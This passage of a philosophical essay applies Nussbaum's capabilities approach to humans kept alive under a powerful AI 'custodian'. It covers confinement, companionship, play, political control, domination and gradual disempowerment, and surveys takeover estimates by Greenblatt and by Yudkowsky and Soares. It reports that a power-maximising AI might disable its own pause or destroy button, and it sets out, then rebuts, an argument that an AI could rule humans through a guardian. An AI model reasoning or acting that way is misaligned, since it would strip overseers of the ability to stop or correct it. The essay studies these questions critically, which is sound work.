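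Ending a population humanely also requires controlling its breeding. The breeding ban in the Canadian law that Bourgeois examines is a reasonable way to phase out whale captivity, but doing the same to a people would be an atrocity. The 1948 Genocide Convention counts measures to prevent births within a group as genocide if the intent is to destroy the group.

### Confinement and surveillance for safety

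A custodian may have a good reason for some restrictions, since bodily integrity includes safety from attack as well as free movement. Nussbaum finds reasonable safety rules plausible and leaves them to ordinary politics unless they remove a freedom so important that people's lives are no longer compatible with human dignity. Keeping someone in one town for life surely does that, but a ban on boxing without gloves, her example of a rule to debate, probably does not.

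It matters whom the restriction falls on. If men in a settlement attack women at night, a custodian that keeps the women indoors makes them safer by taking away their freedom of movement, which is part of the same item. Locking up an attacker after a fair trial restricts the person who did the harm. Confining everyone because someone might turn violent is much more like the curfew on women, since most of the people confined threaten nobody.

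Surveillance is harder to judge, because people under it can still go where they like. Suppose every home has a sensor that does nothing except call for help when it detects a beating. Nussbaum's account of bodily integrity includes safety from domestic violence, which outsiders rarely see, so the sensor would protect people whom the police often fail. But it would also search every home without particular grounds, and her list includes freedom from unwarranted searches. People may also speak less freely if they think something is listening.

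Letting any resident switch the sensor off would mostly help violent husbands. It might be better if any adult in the home could turn it on and no other resident could turn it off, although a frightened wife might not dare to turn it on. A judge could reasonably pass the sensor if it stores nothing else, residents can check that it doesn't, and they chose it over less intrusive protection. A custodian that watches everyone and keeps the recordings should fail, however few assaults there are.

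### Display, study and affection

The institutional part of affiliation is fairly easy to test if the judge asks about institutions that a custodian might object to. A tenants' union, or a newspaper that prints complaints, is better evidence than a chess club. If a settlement has had hundreds of clubs over twenty years and none has ever done anything the custodian disliked, the judge should find out why.

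Equal worth is harder to judge, especially when the custodian is kind. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *The Decent Society* (1996), defines humiliation as behaviour or conditions that give a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. This fits Nussbaum's approach well, because people can have such a reason without feeling humiliated. They can also feel humiliated without one, so a judge can't decide the matter just by asking them.

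The hosts of Ishi, the last known survivor of the Yahi people of northern California, wanted to show him to visitors, study him and be his friends. Settlers had killed most of the Yahi. After Ishi came out of hiding in 1911, anthropologists gave him a home in the University of California's museum in San Francisco, where he lived until he died of tuberculosis in 1916. According to Theodora Kroeber's biography, *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961), his hosts grew very fond of him and paid him to work as a janitor, and he turned down a move to a reservation. He also made arrows in front of visitors and helped scholars record his language.

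Much of Ishi's life under his custodians could pass the capabilities test. He had wages and friends, and seems to have liked showing people what he could make. His choice to stay is weaker evidence, since he had no people of his own to return to. After his death, doctors performed an autopsy that his friends knew he would not have wanted. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who had tried to prevent the autopsy, later sent Ishi's brain to the Smithsonian Institution, which did not return it to Californian tribes until 2000.

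Kind treatment is weak evidence of a person's standing when the custodian's curiosity and the person's wishes coincide. Cases where they conflict are better evidence. Being watched or studied is not humiliating in itself, and actors and volunteers in drug trials accept it. It becomes humiliating when people cannot refuse, or when they must stay interesting to be treated well, as they would if the custodian fed them because they were charming.

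Residents' consent does not make contempt acceptable. Nussbaum would not let a government charge citizens for respect, even if it charged only a penny and had given each of them the penny. A custodian likewise may not offer residents better food in exchange for tolerating contempt.

It is doubtful whether a custodian fails the test merely by being fond of its residents as pets. If it keeps this view private and lets them refuse its visitors, criticise it and live as they please, a judge has little to record against it, because the test concerns what people are able to do. The judge has more to record if the residents all know how it sees them. Nussbaum's item on affiliation includes the social bases of self-respect, and it is hard to respect oneself as an equal in a place whose most powerful member openly denies that one is.

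### Whether artificial companions count

A generous custodian could give every lonely resident an artificial companion that was patient, interested and available at any hour. Early evidence on such companions was encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference.

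Most of the benefit seems to disappear over longer periods. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive bot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around nine per cent. The bot improved students' mood but did no more for their loneliness than the journal.

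The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need to give support in order to feel that they matter. If so, making the companion kinder would not help much.

Other trials have also found little benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on social health. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied how 981 people talked to a chatbot, and what about, over four weeks. They detected no significant effect of either on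 loneliness or contact with other people.

The largest of these trials suggests that people can become attached to a companion that does them little good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model to be more or less eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation. The eager versions did not discernibly improve emotional or social health compared with the colder ones, but people who talked to them felt sadder when the conversations ended. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. So even if residents would miss a companion, a custodian can't conclude from that alone that it meets a need.

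Studies of existing users cover longer periods but are less able to establish causes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier continued use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year and found some evidence that using AI for companionship affects loneliness and some that loneliness affects such use, depending on how the researchers measured loneliness.

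The most worrying result for a generous custodian is mainly about AI assistants rather than companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and a difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI. They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

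The effect is small, and knowing what they had given up may have influenced participants' answers. Still, the explanation is plausible. A custodian could weaken people's ties just by being so helpful that nobody needs to ask a neighbour for anything.

For now, an artificial companion should not count towards the threshold for affiliation. Residents who prefer an AI's company meet the threshold if they could also have human friends, but those who have only the AI do not, even if it comforts them. Giving one to people who see almost nobody may still be worthwhile. The UBC team points out that the students it studied had plenty of chances to meet people, and that isolated older adults might benefit more.

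If future companions have experiences of their own, friendship with them could be mutual. But as long as the custodian could rewrite a companion, it would control one side of the friendship, and the companion might need protection too.

### Games and enrichment

Play is activity that people choose for its own sake. Much play consists of games, and the philosopher Bernard Suits describes playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest way, carrying it there, and the golfer accepts them because without them there would be no golf.

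By this standard, most zoo enrichment is not a game. A leopard that searches for hidden meat faces an unnecessary obstacle, but its keepers chose the obstacle and the leopard just wants the meat. Keepers often plan such activities on a calendar, with an aim for each. The animal can ignore a puzzle, but it can't ask for an earlier one or make up its own. The wild mice that ran in wheels were closer to playing, since they came when they liked and got no other reward for running.

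People can still play freely on a schedule if they control it. Players in an amateur football league, for example, can change the fixtures, argue about the rules, or give up football for cards. A judge should therefore look for games that residents invented, especially ones the custodian finds pointless or would rather they didn't play.

Dangerous sports are a good test of a custodian that values long lives. It will dislike climbing without a rope, but for some climbers the risk is part of the appeal. Nussbaum thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether to allow very risky sports, so banning one is not necessarily a failure, but banning every game in which someone could get hurt treats adults like small children.

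### Can play carry a life?

Suits thought play might be all that was left to do in a perfect world. His main character, the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, imagines a Utopia where machines provide everything people want and nobody has emotional troubles. No one there has to do anything, so people do things only for their own sake, and the Grasshopper concludes that they would play games. One man builds houses although there are already plenty. Another works on scientific problems others have already solved, and refuses to look up the answers. In Suits's sense both are playing, because they turn down the easy way for the sake of the activity.

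The Grasshopper then has a disturbing vision in which some Utopians decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves and others that houses built by people are better, outlaw the machines, and eventually forget that building was ever a game.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom returns to this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He thinks technology could make people redundant in their leisure as well as their jobs. People would have less reason to go to the gym if a pill made them just as fit, and parents might doubt whether to read to their children if a machine did it better. But Bostrom thinks much would remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and the ties of culture and tradition. Someone may also want a particular friend to do something, and then no machine can do it instead.

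Much of what Bostrom describes goes beyond play, and I doubt that play could carry most lives by itself.

People still devote themselves to chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades, so a game can absorb someone without being useful. But chess players also have rivals, students and an audience, and sixty years of solitary puzzles would be a much poorer life. Play also could not make up for the other items on Nussbaum's list. Comforting a grieving friend, for example, is not a game, because nobody chose her grief as an obstacle to overcome.

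To give people something serious to do, a custodian could let them cook for, teach and nurse one another if they want to, even where it would do these things better. But withholding a cure to keep doctors busy would be monstrous. The residents should decide which work to keep. They could knowingly give up machine-built houses as a game or a tradition, but a custodian that hid the machines from them would be running an enrichment programme, as zoos do for animals.

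### What a generous custodian could supply

A cruel or neglectful custodian clearly fails the tests of bodily integrity, affiliation and play, and so does one that manages people as a good zoo manages tigers. The tests are less useful for judging a generous custodian, which could easily provide open roads, pleasant neighbours and free time. The most informative cases are those in which people do something the custodian dislikes, because a custodian that tolerates this is doing more than keeping its residents comfortable. For example, a couple may decide to have a child despite a genetic risk that the custodian hoped to eliminate, or a newspaper may call for the custodian's removal.

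A custodian that lets people travel, marry, quarrel and play may still tolerate this only for as long as it likes. People in two settlements might do all these things in exactly the same ways, though the custodian could end them tomorrow in one settlement and would need the residents' agreement in the other. Both settlements would get the same marks on bodily integrity, affiliation and play for what people can do today. Only the security test would distinguish them, and to apply it the judge has to find out who has the final say.

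## Practical reason and control over one's environment under a custodian

Two capabilities on Nussbaum's list bear directly on who has the final say in a settlement. Practical reason is about planning one's own life, and control over one's environment includes political power and property.

The hardest cases depend on practical reason and control over one's environment, because a generous custodian could provide most of the other capabilities without consulting anyone. It could cure diseases, stop violence and build libraries. But it can't give people a share in power while keeping all of it, or let them direct their own lives while planning those lives for them.

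Practical reason also affects how a judge should score the other items, since Nussbaum wants it to be part of all of them. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended policies that make people live healthily, but Nussbaum and Sen reject such policies because they value choice so highly. If a custodian secretly changed everyone's diet and added ten years to their lives, a judge would have to record that people lived longer and also that the custodian took the decision from them.

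### Planning, ruling and owning

Practical reason is hard to observe, because someone who follows the custodian's plan may have thought about it carefully and agreed. If a custodian gives excellent career advice and nearly everyone takes it, this need not count against the custodian, since people also take the advice of good doctors. The judge should look at the few who refuse. If someone who would have made a fine engineer can become a mediocre violinist instead, residents can still plan their own lives. If those who refuse find nothing left to do, they are more like the Crow, who could still make plans but not the kind that had mattered to them.

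A very persuasive custodian is harder to judge. It might persuade everyone without ever threatening anyone, so the residents' agreement would be poor evidence that they had made up their own minds. The judge could check whether residents hear the best arguments against the custodian, and whether they ever decide against it after talking among themselves.

To assess political control, the judge needs to know who can change the rules, who decides what comes to a vote, and whom the guards or machines obey in a dispute. If an assembly has complete power over parks and school holidays but can't discuss who runs the electricity supply, its members don't have an effective share in the decisions that govern their lives.

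Property matters because it lets people act without asking. Until Parliament changed the law in 1870, a married woman's wages in England belonged to her husband. A generous husband might have given his wife all the money she asked for, but she would still have had to ask, even if she wanted the money to leave him. People whose custodian gives them anything they request are in much the same position. They may be richer than a landowner and still be unable to set up a printing press if the custodian doesn't want them to have one.

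### Would a guardian be enough?

Nussbaum lets human guardians represent animals in politics, and an AI far abler than humans could use this against them:

1. An elephant has an adequate share in politics if an able and loyal guardian speaks for it.
2. Humans understand the AI's decisions about as well as elephants understand human laws.
3. So humans have an adequate share in politics if an able and loyal guardian speaks for them, and the AI can supply one.

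Nussbaum's theory supports a reply:

1. What justice requires for a creature depends on that creature's own form of life.
2. The human form of life includes directing one's own life and sharing in rule.
3. An abler custodian does not change the human form of life.
4. So people under such a custodian still have a claim to direct their lives and share in rule, and a guardian who does this for them does not satisfy it.

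On this view, a guardian is right for an elephant because elephants can't take part in making laws, not because human lawyers would be better at it. In the same way, a person who would vote more wisely than their neighbours has no right to cast their neighbours' votes.

The claim that a custodian's superior ability changes nothing fits Nussbaum's rejection of a ladder of nature with humans at the top. Nussbaum remarks that humans come out ahead on intelligence and language in tests that humans invented. Birds are far better at remembering distant destinations, and elephants hear frequencies too low for us. In *Frontiers of Justice* she adds that a creature's capacities affect what can harm it, but do not rank it above or below others in matters of basic justice. A person can suffer a loss by having no say in the laws, and the lawmaker's brilliance does not reduce that loss.

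The weakest step in the argument is the claim that sharing in rule is part of the human form of life. Most people in recorded history have lived under kings, landlords or husbands and had no vote. If a form of life were whatever is common, obedience would belong to it as much as self-government. Nussbaum's norm is an ethical judgement about which human powers are worth protecting, so an AI could agree that humans can govern themselves and deny that this power is one of them.

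Political control probably follows from practical reason, because people who plan their lives need to know what the rules will be and to have some way of changing those that wreck their plans. People without a vote have also repeatedly fought for one, although some electorates have voted their power away. This makes Nussbaum's judgement reasonable, but an AI that weighs these things differently need not accept it.

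The AI's comparison with elephants is also doubtful. Few voters understand monetary policy, but unlike elephants, they can say whether they care more about prices or jobs, and can dismiss a government that gets it wrong. If an AI can explain the main options and people can compare the results with what it promised, they can still share in governing. They could hand over the more technical decisions for a fixed time, as long as they could take them back. If some decisions can't be explained even in outline, a judge should record that people lack control over them, even if the custodian isn't to blame.

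### Children and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Nussbaum also accepts guardians for some humans, so an AI custodian might compare all of humanity to them. The comparison to children is easier to answer, because Nussbaum accepts compulsory schooling as preparation for adult life. A custodian could not use that to justify treating adults as children unless it was preparing them to take over from it.

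A custodian might promise to hand over power once humanity is mature enough. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, point out that a promise of later participation does not satisfy a right to take part now. Thirty-year-olds who had to wait until 50 to vote would not have equal citizenship. A temporary guardianship might be defensible after a catastrophe, but it would need an end date, or a test of readiness that someone other than the custodian applied.

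Nussbaum wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same set of capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them. In a 2009 paper that Wasserman and McMahan quote, she applies this even to people who can't form a view about candidates. She would have a guardian vote on their behalf and serve on a jury in their place if they were called.

Wasserman and McMahan object that the guardian would not be exercising the disabled person's right. Jurors have to set their own interests aside, so a guardian on a jury would have no interests of the person's to represent. Nussbaum herself says that the guardian would use her own judgement and that there would be no point in bringing the person into the jury room. A guardian can represent someone's interests in an election, but voting also means making a decision, and the person has not made one. The right to vote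 includes the right to vote badly, which a conscientious guardian could not do on someone's behalf.

They contrast Nussbaum's proposal with one by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who would also give such people trustees to represent their interests, but would openly call this an exclusion from voting. That description seems more honest, and it is useful for judging a custodian. An AI that represented people's interests perfectly would still exclude them from politics.

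Nussbaum rejects John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes, and says that a reason for excluding people with severe disabilities from voting would also exclude docile people and those who know nothing about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan reply that the people they have in mind cannot vote at all, which is different from voting badly. Both sides would let ignorant people vote, so neither position justifies an AI taking the vote from people merely because it would choose better.

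Other critics want less reliance on guardians. *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all*, a reply to Nussbaum, notes that her emphasis on guardianship challenges disability studies, which tends to stress people representing themselves. This suggests that a custodian should first help people understand and speak as much as it can, and appoint guardians only for those who still can't. If it found people's opinions muddled, it would then owe them better explanations.

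An AI might also offer to predict how everyone would vote and use the prediction in place of an election. Even if its predictions were always right, the AI would be making the decision instead of the voters. Courts already ask people who decide for unconscious patients to choose what the patient would have chosen, but they do so because the patient can't answer. Voters can answer, and they may change their minds during the campaign. They would also have no way to check the AI's predictions if it never tested them with a real vote.

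### The case for stewardship

Nussbaum's view that people now control every habitat seems to give a custodian more support. In her essay for The New York Review of Books, she points out that governments maintain the refuges where African elephants and rhinos live, keep out poachers and spray against tsetse flies. Law and industry also shape the oceans and the air. If people announced that they were leaving animals alone, they would still be in charge and would be neglecting creatures in their power, so the only options left are "types and degrees of stewardship."

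She considers two reasons not to intervene in animals' lives and treats both as provisional. The first is that people are ignorant and will make mistakes, but people can learn, and society blames parents who refuse to vaccinate their children out of ignorance. The second is that intervention is often paternalistic when animals should be free to live in their own way, but society accepts public health insurance and laws against murder without calling them paternalistic. Letting animals starve in the name of their freedom might only show that we don't care about them.

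If a superintelligent AI controlled everything that humans now control, it could apply most of this argument to people. It would be in charge whether it acted or not, and would have little excuse for letting them die of hunger or disease.

An AI custodian would know far more about people than people know about gazelles. Nussbaum's main reason for not trying to stop predation on a large scale is that nobody knows what would happen to the animal populations. An AI that could predict the effects of abolishing cars, alcohol or a religion could not use that reason for leaving people alone. It might still be uncertain about some things, since people often find out what they value only by trying it. But as the AI improved, it would have less reason to hold back out of ignorance, and people would have to depend mainly on its respect for their right to run their own lives.

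Her comparison with public health insurance fails here. Citizens can vote out the government that runs the insurance scheme, so having the scheme is partly their own decision. A custodian they couldn't remove would be imposing it on them, even if every payment were identical.

An AI could also hand control of land, machines and laws back to people, who have run such things before. Humans can't do the same for wild animals, since elephants couldn't maintain a national park's fences or negotiate with farmers. So stewardship could be unavoidable for animals without being unavoidable for humans. Even if the AI were right that people would run things worse, to justify keeping control it would have to show that the results would be bad enough to push them below other thresholds, and that teaching or advising them would not prevent this.

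The argument does establish that a custodian shouldn't stand by during a famine. But the custodian can offer food and medicine without deciding what people grow, whom they elect or whether they take the medicine.

### Sovereignty first

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka give wild animals much stronger protection from stewards. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should be our fellow citizens but wild animals form sovereign communities, with a right to their territory and to run their own affairs. Humans may help them, for example in a disaster, but only in ways that respect their ability to live independently. On this view, we have to ask whether a custodian has any authority over a community before asking how well the custodian uses that authority.

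Yellowstone National Park had to decide how far to respect such independence when its bighorn sheep caught pinkeye, an infection that can blind them. The park left the sheep untreated, and about 300 died. Someone who puts sovereignty first could defend this because the infection occurs naturally in the sheep. Nussbaum would find it harder to accept, because in her view each sheep had a claim to live, and vets could probably have saved some of them.

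The philosopher Oscar Horta objects to *Zoopolis* that most wild animals die soon after birth, so their communities look more like failed states than competent ones. The objection is serious for fish and frogs, which have thousands of young and lose nearly all of them. It is much weaker for humans, who keep most of their children alive and can ask for help when they can't. If an epidemic breaks out among people, a custodian can offer treatment and let them decide whether to accept it, without having to either ignore them or take over.

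Human sovereignty has a different weakness, because a people's government may abuse some of them. A custodian that had to respect every decision by the recognised leaders would have to leave dissidents in prison. Nussbaum's theory handles this better because it focuses on individuals. Under her list, dissidents have a claim against their own government as well as against the custodian, and each person has a claim to an effective share in political decisions. For humans, then, her theory requires much of what Donaldson and Kymlicka want, while also protecting individuals from their leaders.

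### Freedom by permission

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains why people might not be free under a custodian that never interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, whether or not one uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit's later example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in nearly everything but could forbid any of it. In Pettit's sense, power is not arbitrary if the people subject to it can make it serve their interests as they see them, for instance through elections and courts.

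The security test already records when people hold a capability only through someone's goodwill. Pettit's view explains why this matters even if they will never lose the capability. If a custodian were so kind that it was certain never to interfere, its residents could plan with complete confidence, but on Pettit's view they would still be unfree. Many people would probably accept that arrangement, but they would have no enforceable claim against the custodian, and anyone who wanted something it disliked would have to plead for it.

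Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that this definition makes freedom impossible, because enough of a person's neighbours could always band together and take over. Pettit can reply that a crowd, unlike a single master, has to organise first. An AI wouldn't need to organise either. If it is strong enough to overpower everyone, people may be dominated just by sharing a planet with it, however it behaves. A judge who failed every such custodian for that reason alone could not distinguish a tyrant from a custodian that had given up most of its power.

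It seems better to ask how much the custodian has done to put its power under other people's control. It could let them run the power stations it depends on, divide its functions among systems that they can shut down separately, or give an independent court access to its workings. A promise it could break without consequence would count for little. Some domination might remain, and the judge should report it, along with what the custodian could still do to reduce it.

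### A formal account of benefit and domination

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the ideas of Sen and Nussbaum to define when an AI system benefits someone and when it wrongs them. They start with the person's resources *x*, characteristics *c* and social conditions *s*. A way of using the resources, *f*, turns these into a set of functionings:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

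London and Heidari define a person's freedom as all the ways of living within their reach. They rate each way of living on the central capabilities and set a minimum for each capability. The person's *real freedom* consists of the ways of living within reach that meet every minimum. Someone has real freedom if they have at least one such option, even if they choose to live differently.

Any interaction that changes a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions must then leave the person with some real freedom. For each of the person's best life plans, it must also leave within reach a plan that is at least as good by the person's own values.

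Suppose a woman's best plans are farming and teaching, and she ranks neither above the other. A custodian closes the farms and doubles teachers' pay. She can still reach every threshold, so the change meets the condition on real freedom. But if she values the time outdoors that farming gave her for its own sake, and teaching can't provide it, the change fails the condition on life plans. Higher pay doesn't make up for the loss, because London and Heidari don't measure her goals on a single scale.

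They also say when it is acceptable to override someone for their own good. In their example, a man who is busy talking to a friend steps onto the wrong train, and the friend pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows where the man wants to go, the man has made a mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is less trouble than a ride in the wrong direction. A custodian would rarely meet all these conditions, since it could usually explain. Greater knowledge would make it better both at spotting people's mistakes and at telling them in time.

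In their account, one party dominates another when it has enough power over the other's information or circumstances to get the other to do what it wants, whatever the other's own values are. A custodian could have this power through persuasion as well as violence. Under this account, a custodian that has the power but never uses it still dominates, but it would not break the two conditions, because they concern interactions.

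The model has three gaps that a custodian could exploit. First, people who already lack political control have no real freedom for an interaction to destroy. London and Heidari say the minimal duty is then not to worsen their access to basic capabilities. A custodian could meet that duty while keeping all its power. Second, the model treats a person's values as fixed, so it gives no guidance on a custodian that changes them. Third, *θ* depends on the person's characteristics, to allow for profound disabilities. Read literally, this could let a custodian lower the standard by stunting people, which Nussbaum's species norm prevents. London and Heidari don't intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and these gaps are a good reason not to.

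### Making human power the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a goal for the AI itself. Instead of guessing what people want, it would try to increase the number of things they could achieve if they wanted to. They measure a person's power, *W*, roughly as follows:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

Here *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it, given what they know, how well they choose and how others behave. The sum covers all the goals they might have. The parameter *ζ* is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their simulation.

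A woman lives in a house with four rooms, and each goal is to be in a particular room. If she can reliably get to only two of them, counting the one she is in, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Unlocking the other two rooms gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. But if she can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to a different pair of rooms, she can reach any given room with a probability of one half. The squares of these probabilities add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

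Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a human and a green square the human wanted to reach. The robot was not told this goal and got no reward for reaching the square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. One would want a good custodian to move aside like this, but the test had only one person and one door, so there was no disagreement between people and the robot gave up nothing by helping.

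With several people, the objective protects each person's last choice. If *X* is the sum inside the logarithm, the AI tries to keep the total of 1/*X* across people low. Suppose Ann and Ben have two options each, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Leaving Ann with one option raises her part to 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options Ben gains.

This is a very low threshold, though. If Ann and Ben have ten options each, the total is 1/10 + 1/10, or 0.2. Taking one from Ann and giving Ben two more lowers it to 1/9 + 1/12, or about 0.194, so the AI would count this as an improvement even if the option Ann lost was voting. Nussbaum gives whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head as an example of an ability that nobody needs to protect. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts possible outcomes regardless of their importance. They chose this partly because a list of fundamental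 capabilities is hard to compile and requires an AI that understands what the items mean, and a custodian with a wrong list could certainly do harm. But their measure doesn't distinguish a trivial loss from a serious one.

The analysis also shows the AI judging people's competence. The AI would avoid overwhelming people with options, and the best number to offer depends on how well it thinks they choose. With *ζ* at 2, the formula gives about 19 options for one level of rationality and about 6 for a lower one. The AI might even give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more.

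If the AI had one button that paused it and another that destroyed it, it would generally disable the second, because people would lose its help for good if they destroyed it. If it considered itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button as well. People would then have more power by the measure, but the AI would decide whether they could stop it. On Pettit's view the AI would dominate them, and on Nussbaum's they would lack effective control over the decision that mattered most. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might refuse to let people destroy or pause it, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

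### Losing control gradually

So far the custodian has been a single agent that has power and decides how to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

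Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the US economy. If AI did most of the work, most of that labour income would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed it. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions might lose to competitors that didn't, and the winners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

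Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may grow richer while losing influence. Relative disempowerment is harder for a judge of preservation to detect. People might live longer every decade, with more leisure and better medicine, and so do well on life, health and play. Elections might continue on schedule. The judge would see the loss only in practical reason and control, and might miss it even there by looking at a single year.

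Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises this scenario for leaving out people's resistance. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, and might organise against AI long before it replaced them.

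This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and they argue that this would get harder as people lost money and jobs and as AI gave states more influence over what people believe. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while strikes and votes still work, but people may not yet see much to resist at that point.

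A judge can look for this kind of loss by comparing what people could achieve at different times by refusing to cooperate. A general strike might stop the trains and bring down the government in one decade but have no effect thirty years later, even though nobody had banned strikes and the strikers were far better off. If no new power, such as a veto over the machines, had replaced the one they lost, the judge should record a decline in control. The judge would not need to identify a custodian or show that anyone intended the decline.

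## Applying the list to a humanity preserved by AI

A much more powerful AI that took control of the world would make humanity a preserved population only if it kept people alive, and researchers disagree about whether it would. Those who expect it to spare people give different reasons, which affect what sort of life the survivors could hope for.

### Would a powerful AI spare people?

People who think an AI might spare us usually start from how little it would have to give up. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025). Greenblatt imagines an AI that has seized effectively all power. Its growing industry would eventually kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AI had a reason to prevent this. But sparing people would probably delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the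 resources it would eventually control, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough. Another power, such as an alien civilisation, might also compensate the AI for keeping people alive.

Greenblatt guesses that there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive of this kind, and about a 20% chance that the motive would fail to save people, for instance because rival AIs were racing each other. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that at least a slight motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8). An AI might also kill people to win or keep power. Overall, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. If humanity survived, about 35% of people would die on average, so the expected share of deaths is about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative, and one reader replied that an AI had at most a 10–15% chance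 of caring even a little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that an AI would not have a reason to preserve humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is about $77, and says Arnault would not send that much to a stranger who asked for it.

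Greenblatt agrees that the AI would need a motive, so the disagreement is mainly about whether it would have one. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly*, a summary of the debate, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found it plausible that AIs would be somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to animals. Soares accepts in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses still exist, long after most stopped being economically useful, because some people like them. But he thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI like people in that way.

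In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's concern for people could easily take a form people would hate. This matters even if they are wrong about extinction. Just as human conservationists might want to edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature, an AI that liked humanity might want to edit humanity. It might separate people to stop them killing each other, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. These are only illustrations, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to preserve people at all. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others (2025), calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. In September 2026 Soares was still urging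 people to act immediately, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few people to die or nearly everyone, because people would fight back and an AI that beat them would probably kill the rest. He puts a 29% chance on everyone dying or a tiny remnant living on "in zoo-like conditions". Grouping these outcomes makes sense when estimating deaths, but we could still judge how well the remnant lives.

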